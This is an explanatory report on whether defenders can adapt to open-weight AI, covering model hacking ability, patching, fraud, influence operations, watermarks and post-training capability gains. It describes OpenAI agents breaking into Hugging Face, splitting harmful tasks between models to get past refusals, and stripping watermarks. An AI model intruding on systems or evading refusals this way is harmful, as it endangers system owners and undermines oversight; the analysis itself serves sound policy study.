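Someone who wants to break into computers doesn't have to get past a supplier, such as a DNA company. A model stripped of its safeguards can write the attack program, and the attacker can send it over the internet. But the program usually relies on a flaw in the target's software, and it fails if the owner has already repaired that flaw.

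Defenders can try to make these repairs before open-weight models are able to find the flaws. The plan has five steps:

1. A developer trains a closed model that finds software flaws better than earlier models did, and keeps it on its own servers.
2. The developer lets people who maintain important software use the model before the public can.
3. The maintainers find flaws with it and publish patches, which are corrections to the faulty code.
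4. Everyone who runs the software installs the patches.
5. Some months later, an open-weight model reaches the same ability. If the plan has worked, the flaws it can find are mostly gone.

The time between the first and last steps is an example of the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability spreads beyond a few controlled models. Step 4 is the hardest to speed up because it depends on millions of owners who may never have heard of the flaw.

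### How far open models trail at hacking

The July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models of similar cyber ability. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

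AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking into a website. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even at release. So V4 Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. The simulations also have no staff or software actively defending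 the network.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its set-up for them. A full-length run of the simulated attack also cost less with the open models, at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. But a low price doesn't help much if a model gets stuck at the same step every time.

The main caveat is that AISI says its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability on the same schedule. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. If open models kept to the schedule, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights were due in late July, had not matched it. The Decoder reported that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart,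 K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. But K3 came only about three months after Mythos Preview, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened.

### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access in April through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. These organisations use the model to scan their own software. Anthropic also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported the findings to their maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May.

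OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. It includes Codex Security, a tool that searches a customer's code for flaws and proposes patches, and a more permissive model for vetted security professionals. In a third part, Patch the Planet, OpenAI pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers.

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws in real open-source software, so they knew what the systems should find.

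| Programme | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Check on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | Over 10,000 of high or critical severity | No total given; Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox | Partners' own reviews |
| Glasswing's open-source scan | 6,202 of high or critical severity, by the model's estimate | 75 of the 530 reported to maintainers | Outside firms reviewed most of a sample of 1,752 and 90.6% were real |
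| Daybreak's Codex Security | No total given | 70,000 marked as fixed by people, over 500,000 by software | OpenAI's own count |
| Patch the Planet, first week | 51 issues in 19 projects | 19 | Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | 54 planted and 18 real | 43 planted; 11 patches for real ones | DARPA's organisers |

These figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) doesn't give the severity of the half a million fixed findings, and many could be trivial. The table's data on Patch the Planet comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, whereas OpenAI reports hundreds of issues for review and dozens of accepted patches.

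The most informative check is of Glasswing's open-source scan, in which six security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, tried to reproduce the flaws. They confirmed that nine in ten were real but agreed with the model's high or critical rating for only 62.4%, so the model overrates many flaws. The check is good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but it doesn't show that anyone's computer has become safer.

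To repair software before open models can attack it, maintainers have to fix the flaws the model finds, and by 22 May they had patched only about 14% of the serious ones reported to them. That count was early, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and a serious one took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, and it still had 827 confirmed flaws to report. OpenAI cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the new code. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. The difference suggests that repairs are now limited more by a shortage of people to make them than by the difficulty of finding flaws.

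In response, OpenAI has committed $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access, starting with American defenders that have few resources, such as water companies, community banks and open-source maintainers. This will help a water company only if someone there has time to use it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August, AI companies including Google and Microsoft called on organisations to fix existing weaknesses in their software and on leading developers to support the defenders of critical infrastructure.

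Models can also write patches, but these need checking. *PatchBench* (2026) cites a study of patches from Anthropic's Claude Code and from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition. In that study, 16% to 38% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. A patch can, for example, block the one input used in a test and leave the underlying mistake in place. A maintainer who accepts such a patch may close the report and stop looking for the mistake.

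### Whether the open model finds the same flaws

The plan assumes that an open model will later find roughly the same flaws that the closed model found first. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) recalls an old argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that if software contains a great many flaws, removing one barely changes the total, and an attacker may well find a different one.

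Suppose that a share $o$ of the flaws an open model can find are ones the closed model had already found, and that defenders have fixed a share $f$ of those. The share still available to the attacker is

$$1 - o f.$$

The overlap between the flaws found by models of similar strength matters more than any total in the table. In a hypothetical case where the defenders' model has found 80% of the flaws an open model finds, and defenders have fixed three quarters of those, 40% of the flaws the open model finds can still be exploited. If the overlap is only 30%, 77.5% can still be exploited, even though defenders have done just as much repair.

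At Mozilla, Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. A stronger model evidently finds many flaws that a weaker one misses, so defenders have to repeat the search with each new generation of models. Mozilla's results don't show how much the flaws found by two equally strong models would overlap.

Sistany adds that organisations tend to fix the easiest flaws first, so those left unfixed tend to be the harder ones. These are often built into how parts of a system trust each other, which also makes them valuable to an attacker. A list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is valuable too, since an intruder who steals it doesn't need a model to find them.

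### From a patch to a patched computer

Once a patch exists, a simple model can show how much time matters. If the number of unpatched systems halves every $h$ months, the share left after $t$ months is

$$s(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The table applies this to AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months. The numbers are illustrative. The last two rows assume that defenders take three months to find a flaw, report it and write the patch before installation can start.

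| Unpatched systems halve every | Patch available | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | At once | 25% | about 9% |
| 6 months | At once | 63% | 45% |
| 2 months | After 3 months | 71% | 25% |
| 6 months | After 3 months | 89% | 63% |

Defenders who install patches quickly benefit a lot if an open model arrives three months later. If the patch comes late and defenders install it slowly, most systems are still open to attack when the model arrives, even with the extra three months.

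Actual patching looks closer to the slow rows. Sistany summarises figures from the 2026 edition of an annual data breach report by Verizon, an American telecoms company. They cover a US government catalogue of flaws that are urgent to fix because attackers have already used them. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and left 16% completely untouched. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

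The median makes the situation look better than it is. If half of the remaining unpatched systems were fixed every 43 days, only about 14% would be left after four months. But organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, so the median must cover only the flaws they finished fixing. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) also warns that repair times can be skewed, with a long tail of very late repairs. A single half-life doesn't account for these late repairs, and an attacker who scans the internet for unpatched machines will find the systems still waiting for them.

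Organisations don't seem to be repairing each flaw more slowly. Those in Verizon's data still took a median of nine days to close the flaws they dealt with, but they had 78% more cases to handle. Qualys' *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) relays the Verizon report's suggestion that this pace may be close to the fastest possible for any process that waits for people to review and approve changes. Qualys supplied data for the report and sells automated repair, so it benefits from this conclusion. Still, more AI-found flaws will probably lengthen the queue. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that excess submissions have already forced some programmes that pay for flaw reports to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data transfer tool.

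Attackers have become faster. Google's researchers track the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. That time was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024, the first known attack came one day before the patch on average, and in 2025 it came an estimated seven days before.

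The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they exploited secretly for months can pull it below zero, so it doesn't mean that patches usually come too late. It does mean that many attackers find flaws without waiting for an open model to catch up. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network in incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview came out. Early access can still help, because a maintainer who finds a flaw that attackers are secretly using can end the attack for everyone who installs the patch.

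### A patch shows attackers where the flaw was

When a company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and look for the flaw in the code that changed. This used to take an expert days or weeks, during which many users could update. If a model can do it in an hour, the patch helps people attack users who haven't installed it yet.

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can find and exploit a flaw by comparing a program before and after its repair. They took 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects. For each flaw, they gave the agent both compiled versions of the program, without source code or a description of the flaw. The agent first had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the new one. It then had to write a working exploit that used the flaw to read a secret file on another machine. The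 researchers checked the logs by hand for cheating.

| Model | Found the flaw | Exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 64% | 0% |

To test how much the patch revealed about the flaw, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 on 20 of the tasks with and without the repaired version. The model exploited five of the flaws when it had the repaired version and two when it didn't. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

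The open model Kimi K3 could not turn a patch into an attack by itself, but it found the flaw in nearly two thirds of cases, and a skilled person could then build the attack. Many real tasks are also easier than this test, because open-source projects usually publish the source code of their patches.

Wijayadi and colleagues also tried standard hardening, a defence that programmers can add when they compile software and that protects even against flaws nobody has found yet. One form of hardening loads the program at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. GPT-5.6 had exploited 20 programs without hardening, but it exploited only two of them with it. Hardening doesn't repair the flaws, though, and a better model may get round it.

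Defenders can also install patches faster. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations measure how long a critical patch takes to reach all of their machines, then look for delays that serve no purpose. Some delays are useful because they allow time to test for faulty updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A hospital that tests each update for a week reduces the risk of such a failure, but also gives attackers a week to study the patch and exploit the flaw it fixes.

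### Devices that never get a patch

Some machines never receive a patch. The maker of a cheap camera may have gone out of business or support each model for only two years. A factory may run a controller that it can't stop for an update. Many home routers don't update themselves, and their owners don't know to update them.

If a share $z$ of systems never gets the patch, the earlier formula becomes

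$$s(t) = z + (1-z)\,2^{-t/h},$$

which never falls below $z$, however long open models take to catch up. Suppose one device in ten is beyond repair and the rest halve every two months. About 18% are then still vulnerable after seven months, instead of 9%, and more than half of those will stay vulnerable until somebody replaces them.

These devices are often exposed to the internet. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes spies targeting routers and virtual private network (VPN) equipment, which connect an organisation to the internet and usually can't run software that detects intruders. An attacker who controls such a device may go unnoticed for a long time.

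Owners can replace an unsupported device, disconnect it from the internet or put it on a separate network where it can't reach anything important. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at log-in and detailed logs. These measures limit what an attacker can do after the first break-in. In the longer run, the law can reduce the number of abandoned devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle flaws in their products, but Sistany notes that this part applies only from 11 December 2027. By AISI's estimate, an open model would have caught up with Mythos Preview more than a year before then.

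### Who gains when defenders use open models too

Defenders also need models after an attack has started. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed partly because it used AI to sort through its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then had over 17,000 recorded events to examine. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Fable blocked this work.

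So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before they need one, but stressed that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

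The intruding agents ran on OpenAI's own closed models, which the company had been testing without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The incident therefore doesn't show how much open models help attackers, though it is good evidence that an open model can help a defender.

Developers of closed models can solve part of the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both let verified security professionals use models with fewer restrictions. If Hugging Face had arranged this in advance, its requests might have gone through, though it would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company. Running GLM-5.2 avoids sending them out but takes about eight data-centre chips, so a small firm would probably have to rent a machine during an emergency.

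The industry's open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. It says open models would let many teams find and repair flaws, while reliance on a few closed ones would create "single points of failure". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend but Anthropic did not.

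Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on the company's website. He agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, and he opposes a ban. But Anthropic does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

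The Next Web points out that Anthropic had argued differently a month earlier. When a US export-control order led it to switch off two of its models in June, the company objected that other models already offered the same capability. That reasoning implies that a restriction mainly takes a model away from people who obey rules, which is close to the letter's argument. Both sides also have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

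Whether software can be repaired in time depends partly on which models attackers and defenders could use before the release. A large bank with early access to Mythos Preview gains little when an open model matches it. A maintainer with no budget gains more, as does a company whose hosted model refuses to read its attack logs. A criminal banned by Anthropic and OpenAI may gain the most. Attackers can also use a newly found flaw the same day, while a maintainer has to write a patch and wait for other people to install it. This delay favours attackers when a strong open model first appears. It matters less for software that updates itself within days, and most for routers that nobody updates.

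Amodei's tests could measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws, but not how many defenders will use it or how quickly their customers will install the repairs.

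## Can fraud, influence operations and intimate deepfakes be stopped where they land?

Attackers can also use a model to deceive or humiliate people, without needing a laboratory or a software flaw. The model supplies the content, such as a cloned voice, a fake news article or a fake nude. But a fraudster still has to get money out of a bank, a propagandist needs an audience, and someone who publishes a fake nude needs a site or app to carry it. Banks and online platforms can change their rules at any time, however old the model is.

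### From a cloned voice to a bank transfer

Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* describes a fraud against Fideuram, the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. The fraudsters then used AI to clone the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm and phoned Molesini to confirm the request. Molesini believed it and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026).

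About €95 million left the bank, mainly for accounts in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram later noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped recover roughly €53 million. About €36 million more disappeared into cryptocurrency through a chain of accounts. These figures come from unnamed sources and leave about €6 million unexplained.

Four controls could have come into play between the phone call and the last transfer:

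| Control | How it works | Would it have helped Fideuram? |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Whoever receives the request rings the supposed sender on a number already on file | Very probably, if Molesini or his staff had rung Messina before paying |
| Payee-name check | The bank compares the name the payer enters with the name on the account | Not if the fraudsters gave the account holder's real name |
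| Delay | The bank holds an unusual payment while somebody looks into it | Possibly, since the bank did notice irregularities later |
| Liability | A bank that handles a fraudulent payment bears part of the loss | Only if it fell on the receiving banks, since Fideuram was already losing its own money |

None of these controls depends on which model the fraudsters used. The call-back also doesn't depend on how good the imitation is, because calling a known number reaches the real person unless the fraudsters have also taken over the phone line. The lawyer's call to Molesini looked like a second confirmation, but it came from the same people as the message.

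Companies often call to verify a payment request too late. India TV's *Mumbai 'boss scam' exposes new cyber fraud tactic* reports that in August 2026 a manager in Mumbai sent 19.8 million rupees after receiving WhatsApp messages with his director's name and photograph. He rang the director's real number only after paying. The police still secured about 92% of the money because he reported the fraud quickly. The fraudsters apparently didn't use a cloned voice.

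Asking the caller a question is becoming a less reliable way to detect a deepfake. In an early case in Hong Kong, an employee joined a video conference in which everyone else was fake, and the company lost about $26 million in 15 transfers. According to TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions*, police found that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim. A simple question might have exposed the fraud, but newer tools can imitate a face and voice during a live conversation.

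In other scams, the victim has no real sender to call to check. Hindustan Times' *76-year-old woman loses ₹2.82 crore to deepfake investment video of finance minister* describes a pensioner who made 20 transfers over nearly seven months to accounts the fraudsters had given her. She stopped after her son told her it was a fraud. The account names would have passed a payee-name check because they were the ones she expected, but a bank that noticed the pattern would have had many chances to hold a payment and talk to her.

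### What changed when UK banks had to pay

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks a victim into sending money. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to refund consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, a bank can deduct up to £100 unless the victim is vulnerable, and can reject a claim if the victim was complicit or particularly careless. The rule doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency transactions. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that the UK is the only country that requires such refunds.

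The receiving bank's share gives it a financial reason to look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. Recovering the money later is a poor substitute. The sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. The main alternative source of data is UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association. The two seem to disagree about whether fraud fell:

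| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Losses by date of payment, domestic transfers (Frontier Economics) | 2023 average | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Losses by date the claim closed, all APP fraud (UK Finance) | £459.7 million in 2023 | £576.4 million in 2025 |
| Share of losses refunded (Frontier Economics) | 54% | 65% |
| Share of personal customers' losses returned (UK Finance) | 68% in 2023, 61% in 2024 | 64% in 2025 |

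The losses differ mostly because the two sources date them differently. If a victim sent money to a fake investment fund in 2023 but discovered the fraud and got a decision in 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025 and Frontier counts it in 2023. To compare periods fairly, Frontier includes only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objects that this leaves out many slow investment and romance scams. Frontier accepts that it can't yet judge investment scams, which made up 38% of the losses in UK Finance's report. When Frontier sorted its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

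The evidence on refunds is also mixed. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. But this headline figure excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the rule, which were nearly a third of the total. Frontier's broader measure rose by 11 percentage points. UK Finance's figures show that personal customers got back a smaller share in 2025 than in 2023, though a larger one than in 2024. The two sources cover different firms and payments, so neither is conclusive.

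If domestic fraud did fall, the refund rule may not be the only reason. Losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). Some firms may have been preparing for the rule, whose terms were final by December 2023, but many also had other reasons to invest in fraud controls. The rule applied to all firms at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group to compare them with.

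Frontier's best evidence that liability reduced fraud is that the worst firms improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. We would expect this from liability, since the worst firms had the most to lose. But firms' figures tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, and some firms were catching up on basic controls. One firm told Frontier that its new liability was "the main driver behind the investment".

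Some fraudsters probably switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Personal losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the refund rule caused all of this increase, the increase would offset just over half of the £73 million reduction. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, though Frontier's total already includes many of them. But Frontier thinks AI tools would have increased fraud without the rule. If so, the rule prevented more losses than the comparison with 2023 suggests.

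CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a senior manager, is the category most relevant to cloned voices. UK losses from it fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million in 197 cases. Losses to criminals posing as the police or bank staff fell by 18%. Better imitation tools evidently did not make these scams grow. The numbers for CEO fraud are small, though, and one case like Fideuram's would have been more than ten times the annual total. Most of the victims were businesses, and the refund rule covers only very small ones, so other controls such as payee-name checks may explain more of the fall.

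Losses to investment scams instead rose by 40% to a record £221.5 million. A name check helps little here, because the victim sends the money to the payee he intended. UK Finance argues that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost, since two thirds of APP fraud cases start online. Banks would save money if they did, but a platform can remove a fraudulent advert before anybody contacts a bank. In one test, sharing the banks' intelligence with a large platform increased its detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. The regulator, which can only set rules for payment firms, planned to consult on changes to the refund rule in December 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

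### Why platforms look for accounts

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Platforms such as Facebook mostly look for groups of accounts that secretly work together, and focus less on whether AI wrote the posts. Plenty of honest users translate or polish their posts with AI, and propagandists can write without it. AI detectors also make mistakes. One that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written posts would flag a million for every 100 million such posts it checked.

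A group of fake accounts leaves traces however well its posts are written. The operator may have registered the accounts in one batch, run them from the same devices or had them share a link within minutes of each other. A platform that finds these traces can remove the whole network at once. AI weakens some of these clues, because a model can word every post differently and agents could give each account its own interests and working hours. Platforms will have to rely more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as devices, phone numbers and payments for adverts.

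In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, had switched from OpenAI's hosted models to uncensored derivatives of Meta's Llama 3. The network ran these on its own servers, so no AI company could see its requests or close its account. Recorded Future counted more than 300 websites that the network had set up that year, many posing as local news outlets.

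The number of sites doesn't show how many people read them. Recorded Future considered CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks, but mainly because influencers spread its stories on social media. The network's best-known success came in 2023, before Llama 3 existed, when members of the US Congress repeated a false story that Ukraine's president had bought yachts with American aid. The open model made it cheaper to fill websites with articles, but the network still depended on social media accounts to reach an audience, and platforms can limit or remove those accounts.

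### Whether persuasive models make up for a small audience

More persuasive text could partly make up for having fewer readers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers.

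An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, is more informative about open weights. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. Extra training for persuasion made a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. Anyone with a model's weights could train it the same way. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

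Experiments like these recruit people to take part in a conversation, but a propagandist has to get their attention first. Suppose an operation reaches $N$ people, a share $a$ of them engage with it, and a share $e$ of those change their minds. It then persuades

$$N \times a \times e$$

people. If it reaches a million people, one in a thousand has a proper conversation with its chatbot and 5% of those change their minds, it persuades 50. A model three times as persuasive would raise this to 150. To cancel the improvement, platforms would have to cut the number of conversations by two thirds.

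Platforms seem able to limit an influence operation's reach when it depends on fake accounts they can find. This is much harder if people seek out a chatbot themselves, or if the operation contacts them by phone or private message. Limits on reach can therefore offset a good deal of a model's persuasive power in public feeds, but much less in private conversations. Even an operation that reaches few people can matter in a close local election.

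### Watermarks and labels need the user's cooperation

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI output. In a well-known method for text, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", at every step. The software nudges the model towards green tokens. Someone with the key can later count the green tokens $g$ in a text of $T$ tokens and calculate

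$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

Ordinary text should score near 0. If 150 of 200 tokens are green, the score is about 7, which would almost never happen by chance.

The software that picks each token adds a text watermark by nudging those picks, and a weight holder controls that software. If he leaves the nudge out, a watermark detector scores his text about the same as human writing. The original Stable Diffusion code added its invisible watermark to images in a separate step, which users could delete. Researchers have also trained models to produce watermarked text without a separate step, but further fine-tuning can remove this ability.

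Provenance labels, such as the Content Credentials that some cameras and image editors attach, are signed records of where a file came from and how it was edited. A fraudster has no reason to attach an honest label, and a screenshot usually loses it anyway. Most genuine photos have no label either, so a missing label doesn't show that a picture is fake. Labels are more useful for showing that a news agency's photo is authentic. They also help platforms label output from hosted services that cooperate.

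### Removing intimate images

To find copies of an intimate image, platforms use a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that, unlike a checksum, changes only slightly when the image does. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, works like this:

1. The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, which calculates the hash. The image never leaves the device.
2. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.
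3. The companies compare it with the hashes of images on their services and remove matches that break their rules.

PDQ, the hash StopNCII uses for photos, has 256 bits. Two unrelated images differ in about 128 of them, and platforms commonly treat a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. This catches resized and recompressed copies, but heavy cropping can defeat it. Matching also does little against new images, because someone with an image model can make another fake from the same photo in a minute, and it will have a different hash. The victim also needs a copy of the image to calculate the hash, and she may not know it exists.

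The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of, but a new fake requires a new request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

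The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so outsiders have no standard figures for judging compliance. An experiment from before the Act suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference. In 2024, researchers led by a team at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported them. They reported 25 as copyright violations, which US law gives platforms a strong reason to remove, and X removed them all within about a day. They reported the other 25 under X's policy on nonconsensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks. The test covered one platform and few images, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

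The 48-hour deadline could also lead platforms to remove lawful material without checking it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has criticised the Act for lacking safeguards against false requests.

Even prompt removal can come too late. If the number of people who had seen an image doubled every six hours, ten viewers would become 2,560 in 48 hours, more than the number of pupils at most schools. A bank can refund stolen money, but a platform can't make classmates forget a picture or delete copies they may have saved. A site in another country may also ignore an American removal request, so a victim may get an image taken off Instagram and still find it elsewhere.

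Pupils can also share a fake in a private group chat. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company that runs it can't read the messages or find the image by comparing hashes on its servers, but it can still act on a report from someone in the group. Earlier intervention has to target the tools, through filters on public image-editing demos or the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. When a teenager runs the model on his own computer and sends the picture to friends, those friends are usually the first people who can stop it.

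## Does time favour the defender or the weight holder?

Someone who downloaded an open-weight model in 2024 can still run the same file years later. They may be able to do more with it by then, because people keep finding better ways to use old models. But the banks, software makers and DNA suppliers they would have to get past may also have improved their checks. Whether the file becomes more or less dangerous depends on which of these changes is faster.

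### Getting more out of the same file

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways of improving a model after its initial training. They sorted them into five groups:

- better prompts, such as asking the model to reason step by step
- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser
- scaffolding, meaning a program that splits up a task and passes the parts to copies of the model
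- choosing the best of many attempts
- fine-tuning on better data

The study compared these techniques by estimating how much more training a model would have needed to do equally well without them. If a model trained with computing power $C$ and using the technique matches an ordinary model trained with $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5 on the benchmarks studied, and some had more than 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

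In one example, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the one most likely to be right. This worked better than a model with 175 billion weights that answered once and had taken about 26 times as much computing to train. But each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. A company with millions of users would struggle to pay for that, but an attacker who needs one good answer might not mind.

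These figures probably exaggerate the general benefit. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, and researchers tend to publish the tests where their method does well. A large gain can also mean that more training would have done little to improve results on that test. Many of the techniques improve only one kind of task, and the gains from several of them are unlikely to multiply. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a 2026 model has less to gain from adding them than a 2023 model did.

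More recent experiments still find substantial gains. In early 2025, "s1: Simple test-time scaling" described fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the previous September, on 1,000 examples of long reasoning. The original model solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult maths competition, and the fine-tuned version solved 17 when the software also made it reason for longer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip per hour.

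In another 2025 experiment, this one on hacking, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on a single H100 to improve an agent built on an open-weight model. The attacker could rewrite the agent's prompts, let it try more often or train it on its own successes, but had no help from a stronger model. The agent's score on a set of practice hacking problems rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. In Z.AI's 2026 test on software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved about 24% more tasks in six hours than in two, a smaller gain that came from extra time alone.

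An attacker can also combine an old model with a newer one. The reasoning examples for s1 came from a newer Google model, which accounts for part of the old model's improvement. Models can also be combined without any training. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt divided harmful tasks between a capable hosted model and a weaker open one. The hosted model handled difficult steps that looked innocent, and the open model handled easy steps that the hosted one would have refused. The pair succeeded much more often than either model alone.

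An attacker will usually do better to download a newer open-weight model than to improve an old one. Improving old weights matters most when newer models lack something the attacker wants, for instance because their developers filtered the training data.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers treat any measured capability as a lower bound and leave a safety margin by adding protections before a model reaches the level that worries them. They think a smaller margin may be enough if the developer can monitor how people use the model and intervene. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so it needs the larger margin.

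### How society adapts

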